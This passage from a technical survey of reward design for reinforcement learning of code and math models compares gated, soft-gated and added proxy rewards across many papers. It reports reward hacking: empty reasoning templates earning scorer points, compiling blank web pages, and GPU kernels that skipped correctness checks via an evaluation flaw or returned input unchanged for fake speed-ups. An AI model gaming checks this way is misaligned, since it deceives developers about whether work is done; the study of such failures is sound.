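In the all-pass group, the test term is zero and the proxy term is ±1.41 times the weight, or ±0.014 if the weight is 0.01. GDPO's last step rescales every group in the batch by the same factor, so these advantages stay small relative to those from mixed groups. GDPO therefore restores the weight's effect, but it still amplifies small differences in proxy scores, because its first step gives scores of 0.69 to 0.71 the same spread as scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

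Separate standardisation also changes how large a proxy weight can safely be. Zhan and colleagues worked out the worst case for weights of 1 − λ on the tests and λ on the other score. After standardisation, a pass leads a failure by at least 2 on the test term, while two proxy scores in a group of G can differ by up to √(2G). Every pass keeps a higher advantage than every failure if

λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G))

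The limit is 0.37 for groups of 6 samples, 0.26 for groups of 16 and 0.15 for groups of 64, compared with 0.5 for a plain sum of scores between 0 and 1. A hard-gated proxy doesn't need this limit because failing samples already have the lowest proxy score in the group.

Liu and colleagues combined GDPO with a gate in the mathematics experiment described earlier, where the model earned credit for brevity only if its answer was correct. The model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on the AIME problems, against 53.3% with GRPO, and this time it did better than before training. It gave answers that were too long 12.3% of the time, against 29.2% with GRPO. Much of the damage that seemed to come from the gate was therefore caused by how GRPO standardised the sum.

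The gains were smaller on programming problems. GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than GRPO's on four benchmarks when the reward combined the share of tests passed with a gated bonus for brevity. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for running without errors, that lead almost disappeared, although GDPO's programs still crashed or failed to compile slightly less often.

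### Partial credit for failing programs

None of these variants helps when every sample in a group fails a strict gate, because the rewards are all zero and standardising them leaves them at zero. The designer has to find some difference between the failures to reward.

Sijwali and Saha score a failing program by how far it gets when it runs. A program that passes no test still gets 0.4 if it runs but prints nothing, and 0.6 if it prints anything. They estimated that about 60% of the failing programs in their benchmark printed a wrong answer and about 25% printed nothing, often because the program computed the answer but never printed it.

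They trained with PPO, but the same reward stages can be applied to GRPO. Suppose one function does not compile, one runs without printing anything and two print wrong answers. The rewards are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the advantages are −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. Training then favours printing something, which is useful only if the printed answers later become correct. Once all four functions print wrong answers, each earns 0.6 and every advantage is 0, so the rewards again provide no training signal.

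Their evidence that the stages help is thin. After training, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60% in the best version, but only one of its 20 programs passed any test. They did not train a version with a pass/fail reward for comparison.

Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, uses similar stages to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 unfamiliar software libraries:

| How far the program gets | Reward |
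|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| Stops with an error while running | 0.3 |
| Runs, but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| Passes automatically generated tests | 1.0 |

The full system solved 61.4% of tasks on the first attempt, and the same system with a pass/fail reward solved 34.2%. The full reward also includes terms for code quality and agreement among samples, so the stages do not account for the whole difference. They probably account for much of it, because plain GRPO with the staged reward alone, without the system's reusable code patterns or its sequence of harder tasks, solved 52.7%.

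Kadam acknowledges that programs with wrong results receive partial credit. Among programs that returned the expected type, 18.2% of plain GRPO's and 8.1% of the full system's gave results that did not match the reference. A reward of 0.7 for the right type didn't stop the generator from learning to compute the right value, at least in this setting.

The share of tests passed is a finer measure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with a pass/fail reward on three models, keeping everything else the same. They trained all three with GRPO and one also with RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the average score on two benchmarks after training.

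| Model and method | Solved at first attempt, pass/fail → share of tests | Solved within 16 attempts, pass/fail → share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% → 40.9% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% → 40.8% | 58.8% → 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% → 44.2% | 59.1% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% → 22.8% | 30.5% → 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the main GRPO run but did not lead to better programs in the end. Switching from partial credit to pass/fail a third of the way through training did not clearly help either, nor did giving harder tests more weight.

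Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every sample had failed. For each, they applied one small update and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. On average its probability hardly changed, because different samples pushed the update in different directions. One problem asks for the product of all the other numbers in a grid, modulo 12345. A program that relied on dividing enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while one closer to the efficient solution passed fewer because of a logic error, so partial credit favoured the first program. A language model classified the failures, and on 57.4% of the problems at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one.

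A program can also make progress and still score below the mean. In an example from *Beyond Binary* (2026), a suite has 100 easy tests, which samples pass 95% of the time, and one hard test, which they pass 20% of the time. A program that passes 90 easy tests and the hard one scores 14.17, below the average of 14.38, even though the hard test has more than four times the weight of an easy one. The paper shrinks the weight of each easy test in proportion to how many there are, which gives the program a clearly positive advantage.

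Zhan and colleagues give more informative partial credit by testing repairs one at a time. They insert each of the generator's edits into an otherwise correct program and check whether the program passes, so fixing one bug out of two earns more than fixing none. When they replayed the same samples under different rewards, every advantage was zero in 65% of groups with tests alone, 48% with a penalty for long edits gated by the tests, and 39% with their reward. In most of that 39%, all six samples were the same correct fix. The method needs a reference repair for each bug, which most prompts for new programs lack.

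### HERO: letting a reward model rank the failures

The banded score takes a different approach to all-fail groups by using the proxies to rank the failures. Tao and colleagues call their version HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) and tested it on mathematics. A rule-based checker decides whether an answer matches the known one, and a reward model gives each answer a score m. HERO takes the banded formula given earlier and replaces P/W with

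(m − m_min) / (m_max − m_min)

The formula takes the minimum and maximum scores only from answers in the group with the same verdict. Tao and colleagues set α and β, which determine the widths of the failing and passing ranges, to 0.05 for problems whose answers are easy to check and to 0.1 for harder or mixed sets. These narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only in groups with both passing and failing answers. For example, if four answers all fail with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, their rewards are −α, 0, 0 and α, which GRPO rescales to −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 whatever the value of α.

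HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The paper's formula multiplies the reward by this weight, but all answers to a prompt share it, so standard GRPO would cancel it as well. The weight can affect training only if the implementation applies it to the advantages, as the paper's name for the step suggests.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on three sets of 2,000 problems and tested on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with answers that are hard to check. Before reinforcement learning, its accuracy averaged 48.2% on the first four and 47.1% on the other two.

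| Training problems | Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Checker only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model only | 55.1 | 54.0 |
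| Mixed | Checker only | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every setting. It also had the highest average with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, where it beat the better of the other two rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

Grading the failures mattered more than grading the successes. When only rejected answers received graded rewards, accuracy was 61.4% on the easily checked benchmarks and 68.4% on the harder-to-check ones, compared with 59.4% and 62.2% when, it appears, only accepted answers did. The second figure in each pair seems to cover just one of the two harder-to-check benchmarks, on which full HERO scored 73.2%. The result would fit the main benefit coming from all-fail groups, which otherwise teach the generator nothing.

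Another possible explanation is that HERO gained partly by restoring some credit to correct answers that the checker had rejected. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the checker accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68.4% of the correct ones, so some of the "failures" that the reward model ranked highly were probably correct. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

A plain weighted sum of the checker and reward-model scores did worse than HERO, which scored 62.0% on the easily checked benchmarks. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, the sum scored 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%. The low result at 0.9 may be due to the scale of the reward-model scores, which have no fixed range. Their average climbed above 30 in one run, so unless Tao and colleagues rescaled them first, a reward-model score weighted at 0.1 could easily outweigh the 0.9 for being correct.

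That run also shows the danger of letting a reward model rank failures. With the reward model as the only reward on hard-to-check problems, accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising. When every answer fails, HERO's update depends entirely on the same reward model. Tao and colleagues found that in the median mixed group, the model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time. That test does not measure how well it ranks wrong answers by how close they are to being right, which is what matters when every answer fails.

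The result may not carry over to programs, for the same reason. A judge may rank a tidy program with an unsuitable algorithm above a messy one that is one character away from correct. Li and colleagues found that even ranking programs by test results often led to this mistake.

### More samples and easier tasks

Other remedies leave the reward unchanged and try to get a passing sample into the group. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several, including moving samples to harder prompts, revising failures with the help of known answers, and taking guidance from outside the model. The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. If one sample in 100 passes, a group of eight contains a pass 8% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 47% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one pass takes about 300 samples. A single pass among many failures also gets a very large advantage, so a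 false pass would do more damage.

Some systems discard uniform groups and draw samples for other prompts instead. This saves computing time but teaches the generator nothing about the prompts it cannot solve. When proxies sit behind a gate, the effect also depends on whether the system filters by test results or by total reward. Filtering by test results removes all-pass groups, so the proxies act only in mixed groups, where their weight matters. Filtering by total reward keeps any all-pass group whose proxy scores differ. In Zhan and colleagues' run, filtering by test results would have discarded 65% of the groups, including the all-pass groups, which most directly rewarded smaller edits.

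*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so every pass gets +1 and every failure −1. When every sample in a group fails, the update makes all of them less likely. The paper proves that, on average, a small update of this kind raises the chance that at least one sample in a future group passes. The size of the increase depends on how much the pass probability shifts when the model changes, which is usually very little for a problem that the generator almost never solves.

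Training on easier tasks first raises the generator's pass probability before it reaches the hard prompts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) justifies this with the group probabilities given above, since the generator starts to learn from a prompt once some samples pass. Kadam starts with tasks that need a single library call, moves on to chains of two to four calls, and ends with full programs. The chains get longer when more than half of the samples pass. Adding this sequence to plain GRPO raised the share of tasks solved from 52.7% to 55.4%, although Kadam also added the quality and agreement terms to the reward along the way.

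## Experiments that compare gated, soft-gated and added proxy rewards

Measuring what a gate contributes requires training the same generator several times and changing only the condition under which the proxy score counts. In the few experiments that come close to this, strict gates did better. But in other experiments, learned scores that also distinguished between failing outputs produced better generators than pass/fail rewards did, so a strict gate is not always the best choice.

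### Reasoning scores added to test results

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on about 24,000 problems. Each response contained reasoning and a program. The reward gave one point for the right format, one for passing every test and up to one for the quality of the reasoning, which a learned model scored. To train that scorer, they had a larger model rewrite reasoning to make it better or worse, for instance by closing a gap in the logic or inserting a factual error.

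Fan and colleagues compared a hard gate, a soft gate and plain addition for the reasoning score in three 500-step runs, one for each method. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the hard gate stayed ahead of both alternatives, and plain addition did worst. They plot these results as curves without stating final scores, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

With plain addition, the average reasoning score came close to its maximum of 1.0 within 50 steps, while coding performance stagnated. With the hard gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and coding performance improved steadily. The training setup had no KL penalty. Such a penalty might have slowed the score's rise under plain addition.

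Ranking finished programs wrongly cannot explain the difference, because, format aside, a passing program earns at least 1 point under all three formulas and a failing one earns at most 1. Plain addition has w_T = W, so a failing program can at best tie with a passing one, and the soft gate prevents ties. But failing programs can still score above their group's average. Suppose one program in a group of four passes with a reasoning score of 0.2, and the others fail with reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In the soft-gate column, each failing program passes 80% of the tests, and the last column uses a banded score with α = β = 0.05.

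| Program | Plain addition | Soft gate | Hard gate | Banded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, reasoning 0.2 | +1.04 | +1.31 | +1.73 | +1.72 |
| Fails, reasoning 0.9 | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| Fails, reasoning 0.9 | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| Fails, reasoning 0.1 | −1.65 | −1.51 | −0.58 | −0.74 |

With plain addition, GRPO makes two of the failing programs more likely. The soft gate has the same effect, but weaker. So the generator can still learn to write failing programs with attractive reasoning, even when the test weight is large enough to rank every pair of programs correctly.

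The full method, trained for 1,600 steps with the hard gate, averaged 58.5% over nine benchmark scores, compared with 54.9% for training on tests and format alone and 50.4% for the original model. The gated model also used 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, where its score corresponds to solving 46 of 166 problems, against 39 for the tests-only model. A shorter run with a 4-billion-parameter model gave a similar result, 60 problems against 54. These longer comparisons show that the reasoning score helped when it was gated, but only the 500-step runs compare the gate with its alternatives.

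### Two conditions for a useful test

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how strict the gate was. The generator sees a programming problem and a faulty solution, and must write an input on which the solution fails, along with the correct output for that input. The reward gives one point for triggering the bug and one for predicting the correct output. A separate model scores each reasoning step, such as the bug analysis or the test design, between 0 and 1.

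They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three rules for when the step scores count. The table also includes their standard GRPO run, which used no step scores. Joint success means one test met both conditions.

| When the step scores count | Correct output | Joint success | Successes out of 437 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 81.69% | 25.17% | 110 |
| Always | 78.26% | 23.34% | 102 |
| When either condition holds | 80.32% | 24.03% | 105 |
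| When both conditions hold | 84.21% | 27.69% | 121 |

Compared with using no step scores, the same scorer was associated with better results under the strict gate and worse results under the two looser rules. One response from the ungated run kept the required headings, gave "Logical flaw." as its entire bug analysis and left the test design blank. The scorer had been trained on real reasoning, so its scores for empty templates were unreliable, and the generator could get those scores without doing any analysis.

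If the gate opens when either condition holds, a generator can easily pass it by picking a simple input that does not trigger the bug and predicting the output correctly. It then collects step scores for a test that finds nothing. As in Fan and colleagues' experiment, even the ungated sum could not rank a partial success above a full one, because a partial success earns at most 1 + 1 points and a full success earns at least 2.

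With 437 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the training settings list a single random seed. The 19-task gap between the strict gate and no gate is fairly persuasive when considered with the empty templates, but the three-task gap between the two looser rules could easily be chance.

Besides using a gate, Gan and colleagues applied each step's score only to the words in that step. When they instead averaged the step scores and applied one combined reward to the whole response, joint success was 24.71%, slightly below the run without step scores.

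### Rewards for every step of a software agent

Agents that repair software may take dozens of steps before they submit a patch. Working patches are rare, so designers are tempted to reward well-formed steps along the way. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared adding these step rewards with gating them. A patch scored 10 points if it passed the tests, 0 if it failed and −1 if it was empty. Never submitting scored −2. Each correctly formatted step earned 0.1, and proper tool use earned a further reward. The gate withheld the step rewards unless the agent submitted a non-empty patch.

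Before reinforcement learning, the agent submitted its work on 47.6% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. After 100 training steps with added rewards, it submitted on 1.4%. With the gate, the figure rose to 93.8% at step 75, then fell to 80.6% at step 100. These are averages over three random seeds.

The added rewards have no fixed maximum per attempt. If they accumulate, 20 extra well-formed steps add 2 points, enough to cancel the penalty for never submitting. The proxy total W then grows with the number of steps, so a test weight that is large enough for short attempts may be too small for long ones.

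The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent did not learn to fix more bugs. The agent solved 0.2% of tasks both before training and at every gated checkpoint. At that success rate, a gate that required a working patch would have removed almost every step reward. *What Broke & Why* recommends a hard gate on the final goal only once the model sometimes reaches it. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an easier condition, but their gate rewarded submitting a patch whether or not it worked.

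### A gate that opens when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) also calls its method gated, but it uses the learned score only when every sampled answer is wrong, whereas Fan and colleagues' gate uses it to choose among successes. The method samples eight answers to a mathematics problem and checks them against the known result. If some are right and some wrong, only the checker's verdicts count. If all are wrong, learned scores for the individual reasoning steps replace those verdicts. If all are right, the rewards produce no update.

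In an ablation, Agrawal and colleagues kept the step scores on for every problem and added a bonus of λ to each step's score when the final answer was correct. They tried λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Raising λ did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, particularly on the GSM8K and AMC benchmarks, so adding the reliable signal to the learned one at a fixed weight was not an adequate replacement for keeping them separate.

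Another run removed the gate and trained on step scores alone. Accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 27.7% to 7.2% on AMC and from 72.1% to 67.7% on GSM8K. The run also discarded the answer checker, so the drop may mostly reflect the loss of that information, which weakens the result as evidence for the gate.

The method raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from ordinary GRPO's 24.8% to 27.8% with the smaller model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports larger gains, of about 20% and 12%, because it averages the relative changes across benchmarks. With the larger model, solving three of 30 AIME problems instead of two counts as a gain of about 50%.

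Agrawal and colleagues also rated the answers with a second step scorer that was not used in training. A generator trained only on a combined step score averaged 0.51 from the training scorer but 0.03 from the second one. With the all-wrong gate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Limiting when the learned score applied seems to have reduced over-optimisation. Even so, fewer than 2% of the answers in this comparison were correct in either case.

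### Choosing among finished patches

Selection puts less pressure on a learned score than training does, because the generator does not change in response to the score. In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) compared two ways of choosing one of 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The first runs tests that a model wrote to reproduce the reported bug. The second uses an execution-free verifier, which scores the record of the agent's work without running any code.

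| Selection method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Generated tests | 43.7% |
| Execution-free verifier | 42.8% |
| Both | 51.0% |

The two methods were almost equally good alone, and together they gained another seven to eight points, so they must make partly different mistakes. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that a learned verifier gives a continuous score, which can make finer distinctions than a count of passed tests. For example, if nine of the 26 patches pass every generated test, the tests can't be used to choose among those nine. Running a patch, however, can expose a fault in work that sounds plausible in the agent's own account.

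These figures compare each source of evidence alone with a combination of the two, so they do not show whether a gate or a sum combines them better. A strict gate is also harder to justify here than in training on curated problems, because a model wrote the tests and some may reject a correct patch.

Most of the gain came from the first 16 patches. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which first reported the result, gives 49.4% for the combined method at that point, so the last ten patches added only 1.6 points. Jain also describes an agent trained with test results as its only reward. It solved 42.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 59% when the combined method chose among 16. A developer can therefore leave a learned score out of training and still benefit from using it afterwards to choose among outputs, when the generator can no longer adapt to the score's weaknesses.

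### A learned score that beat the tests

Zhu and colleagues went further and replaced the tests during training with a reward model, CodeScaler, which scores wrong programs as well as right ones. As described earlier, generators trained on CodeScaler did better than those trained on test results. On two sets of synthetic problems, whose tests were less reliable, their average lead ranged from 0.6 to 2.2 points. This result contradicts a general rule that learned scores should never affect the rewards of failing programs.

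An ablation with the 8-billion-parameter generator separates the contribution of the syntax check, CodeScaler's only gate, from that of the scorer.

| Reward | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| General reward model | 29.3% |
| General reward model with the syntax gate | 32.0% |
| CodeScaler with the syntax gate | 38.6% |
| Tests | 37.0% |

Adding the syntax gate and rescaling the scores together gained 2.7 points, and switching to the better scorer gained 6.6. With the weaker scorer, adding the gate was not enough to match the results from using tests.

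Much of CodeScaler's quality also comes from running programs against tests. Its training pairs came from programs that the same 8-billion-parameter model had written while training on test results, so they included many of the mistakes the generator was likely to make. When Zhu and colleagues counted programs as good examples if they passed more than 70% of the tests, instead of every test, the resulting generator's average fell from 38.6% to 37.9%.

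The comparison does not include a test-gated version of CodeScaler's score, which would give credit only to programs that pass the tests. Gating might improve results further by removing credit from wrong programs that CodeScaler scores highly, or it might worsen them because the reward would no longer distinguish among failing programs. CodeScaler's success is good evidence that a learned score can replace tests in these runs, but it does not show that adding a gate would have made the results worse.

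### Why grading failures helped HERO and hurt the others

HERO, the banded reward for mathematics, gained more from grading failed responses than from grading successful ones. But in experiments by Fan and colleagues and by Gan and colleagues, giving learned scores to failures made the generator worse. At least three differences could explain the conflicting results: the range of the scores, the task, and the quality of the scorer.

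HERO confines the scores of failing answers to a narrow band. In the earlier group of four programs, this gives all three failures a negative advantage, while plain addition gives two of them a positive advantage. Tao and colleagues got their best results on easily checked problems with the narrowest band, and widening it added noise. The band's width therefore probably explains part of the difference in groups that contain both passes and failures.

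It cannot explain what happens when every sample in a group fails, because GRPO's standardisation cancels the band. HERO probably gained most from such groups. Agrawal and colleagues' method uses step scores only in these groups and has no band.

The difference between mathematics and code explains even less. CodeScaler graded failing programs successfully, and always-on mixing did not reliably help in mathematics. Restoring credit to wrongly rejected answers is also unlikely to be HERO's main advantage, because Tao and colleagues ran the relevant ablation on training problems whose answers the checker could verify. Wrong rejections should have been uncommon there, although correcting them may well have contributed to the gains on harder-to-check problems.

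The scorers differed both in what they measured and in how well they did it:

| Experiment | What the learned score predicts | Accuracy | Effect of letting it grade failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | whether an answer is correct | 92% of right–wrong pairs, in the median mixed group | better than pass/fail |
| Zhu and colleagues | whether a program passes its tests | 87.9% of right–wrong pairs | better than pass/fail |
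| Gan and colleagues | whether a reasoning step helps towards success | 77.1% of steps | worse than pass/fail |
| Fan and colleagues | whether the reasoning is sound | 62.6% of reasoning pairs | worse than the hard gate |

The accuracies come from different test sets, so their exact order means little, but the gap between the top two and the bottom two is still suggestive. A scorer that predicts correctness has some chance of distinguishing a nearly correct solution from one that is far from working. Sound reasoning is a much weaker guide. Among 33,146 solutions whose code followed the stated reasoning, Fan and colleagues found that 27% of those with flawless reasoning passed their tests, compared with 23% of those with flawed reasoning. Rewarding failed solutions for good reasoning therefore does little to favor the ones that are close to working.

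Accuracy on ordinary outputs is also not enough, as the empty templates showed. A larger scorer doesn't necessarily help either. When Tao and colleagues replaced HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on easily checked problems and fell by 1.8 on harder-to-check ones.

Failed attempts contain useful information, and execution can extract it more safely. Gan and colleagues took the attempts that triggered the bug but predicted the wrong output, ran the reference program to get the right one, and trained the generator to use this information. Without any step scores, this raised joint success from 25.2% to 28.4%, slightly more than the strictly gated step scores achieved. Fan and colleagues combined their gated reasoning score with graded rewards, modelled on an earlier system called StepCoder, for programs that fail to compile,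 crash or fail tests. After 400 training steps, the model trained with both solved 45 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, against 42 with the gated score alone and 40 with the graded rewards alone. These differences are small, but they give no sign that execution-based credit for failures did harm.

The quality of the scorer is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the narrow band is a second safeguard in mixed groups. A direct test would swap the scorers, putting Fan and colleagues' reasoning score into HERO's band and adding a correctness scorer like CodeScaler to the test result without a gate. None of these papers reports that experiment, which would also need larger generators and longer runs. The three gate comparisons on code, test generation and mathematics used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, although they note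 that reasoning can exceed 30,000. Longer training has more opportunity to exploit a scorer's weaknesses, so a score that grades failures safely for a few hundred steps may not do so for thousands.

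## Choosing the gate for web pages, fast GPU code and generated tests

Most of the gates described so far rely on an existing test suite or a known answer. A web page usually has neither, and a generated test suite is itself the artifact being evaluated, so the designer has to decide what counts as passing. The easiest condition to check is that the artifact runs, but it can run without doing the task.

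| Artifact | It runs | It does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot program | finishes in the simulator without an error | carries out the instruction |
| Web page | compiles and loads | shows the right content and responds to clicks and typing |
| GPU code | compiles and returns a result | gives the right result on any valid input, and faster than existing code |
| Test suite | executes | accepts correct programs and rejects faulty ones |

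### Robot programs that run without doing the task

Robot code shows how far apart the two conditions can be. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs for a simulated service robot. Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward was

R = 0.1·syntax + 0.1·linter + 0.8·simulator

This linter checks for common logical mistakes and possible security holes as well as style problems. The simulator flags physically impossible actions, such as a collision or a trip to an unreachable place. The reward is a weighted sum with no hard gate, but if each score runs from 0 to 1, a program that scores 1 in the simulator always outranks one that scores 0.

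| Outcome on 80 test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Impossible action in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Ran, but did not do the task | 0 | 27 |
| Did the task | 0 | 14 |

After training, 41 programs ran in the simulator, but only 14 did the task. If the gate had required only that a program run, about two thirds of the programs that passed would have failed the task, and a style or security score applied after it would mostly have ranked programs that did the wrong thing.

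Requiring success from the start would not have worked either, because the untrained model solved none of the 80 tasks. A designer could instead give credit in stages, as CodeRL does, and count the proxy scores only for outputs that pass the last stage.

### Web pages that compile and stay blank

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained small models to write single-page applications in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. An automated check converts the code to HTML and opens it in a browser, and an error at either step counts as a failure to compile. The reward can combine four scores:

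- a large penalty if the page does not compile
- a linter score, which subtracts 0.5 for each fatal error, 0.1 for each ordinary error and 0.02 for each warning
- a mark from a judge model that reads the source code
- a mark from a judge model that sees only the user's request and a screenshot

When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the compiler and linter alone, its compile rate rose to about 74%, but the visual quality of its pages stagnated. Asked for a tool to plan crop rotation, the model wrote a heading and two labelled input boxes, followed by a string of meaningless words. The code compiled, but the browser showed a blank page. A linter only subtracts points, so a nearly empty page loses few, and nothing else in this reward encouraged the model to add content.

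Adding the code judge restored the gains in quality. The screenshot judge further improved layout, spacing and legibility, but Yang and colleagues consider it optional. They ran each configuration only once, and the model that compared the finished pages came from the same company as the training judges. Similar biases in these models may have exaggerated the improvement, but are unlikely to explain the difference between a blank page and a working one.

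A hard gate on compilation would not have prevented the blank pages, because they compiled. It would still make sense to put the code judge behind the gate, since a judge that reads source code can give a high mark to a page that doesn't compile. The screenshot judge already has such a gate. If the code cannot be converted to HTML, there is nothing to screenshot, and the code gets −0.3 instead of a mark between 0 and 1. A designer could easily strengthen the gate by also rejecting any page whose screenshot is a single colour, although the generator might then learn to show only a heading.

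The visual judge could also make the generator less likely to produce code that compiles. In some runs, Yang and colleagues had the judge name up to three faulty lines of code, and the reward penalised the tokens near them. With full weight on these penalties, the compile rate ended 23.6 percentage points below its peak. Cutting the weight to a fifth reduced the drop to 10.8 points. Having the judge first score the screenshot without seeing the code, then look for the faulty lines, reduced it to 2.0 points.

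### A judge that operates the page

A screenshot shows a page in only one state. It cannot show whether a menu opens or a form rejects an invalid date, and reading the source code is an unreliable way to find out. *The Verification Horizon* describes a static judge that scores screenshots and source code against a checklist. On 671 web tasks, its ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with the human ranking. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties probably counted as a third outcome, since guessing between two would give about 50% agreement. GRPO compares individual pages, so a judge that ranks models well can still give it a poor training signal.

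When the Qwen Team used static judges as the training reward, the generator learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer styling and script code. Their interactive judge works differently:

1. A program extracts the page's structure, including its buttons, fields and keyboard controls, and the system prepares a checklist of critical points and one of details.
2. A planner model writes the complete list of actions, such as clicks, scrolls and form entries.
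3. A browser carries out the actions and records screenshots, changes to the page and error messages.
4. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklists.

Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and code length stayed stable. The Qwen Team credits this to scoring what the page does instead of what its code looks like. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the judge still receives the source code and could be influenced by longer code.

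Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent decide after each click, and it keeps one bad decision from leading to others. But a fixed plan cannot adapt. If a page opens with an unexpected dialog box, later clicks may miss their targets, and a working page may look broken.

The two checklists could be used to build a gate, though the Qwen Team does not describe using them this way. The critical points could decide whether a page passes, and the details and appearance could then be used to rank the pages that do. For a simple requirement, such as a button that adds an item to a list, a fixed script could click the button and check the list. That check would be an ordinary execution test, and the judge model would only have to score what a script cannot check.

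### KernelBench and the CUDA Engineer

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor. Developers often write machine-learning models in PyTorch, a library that already includes fast kernels for common operations, so a generated kernel is useful only if it gives the same result in less time. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks, from single operations to complete neural networks. For each one, a language model receives working PyTorch code and writes a faster replacement. The benchmark compares the outputs of the two versions on five random inputs and times both. Its main measure is

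fast_p = share of tasks whose kernel is correct and has a speed-up greater than p

where the speed-up is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. Suppose that three correct kernels have speed-ups of 0.8, 1.5 and 3, and a fourth kernel is wrong but appears to run 50 times as fast. Then fast_0, which is just the share of correct kernels, is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. The wrong kernel never counts, however fast it is.

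A computer can measure the speed of GPU code directly, which it can't do for readability, but the reward is reliable only if the gate's checking program catches wrong output and the timing is accurate.

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The company claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside analysts could not confirm this. One found that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was three times slower, according to a post cited in *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

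Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana AI acknowledged its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and promised to revise its paper. Rewarding speed only in kernels that passed a correctness gate was a sound design, but a kernel could pass this gate without computing the right answer.

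Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their system's average speed-up was 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The paper's new benchmark tests each kernel with several input settings and starting states, and measures running time in more than one way. On its tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

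### Better inputs and a fairer baseline

A correctness check can work as intended and still accept wrong kernels if its inputs are too similar. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel checked whether its input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test values all lay between 0 and 1, so the output was correct, and the kernel recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

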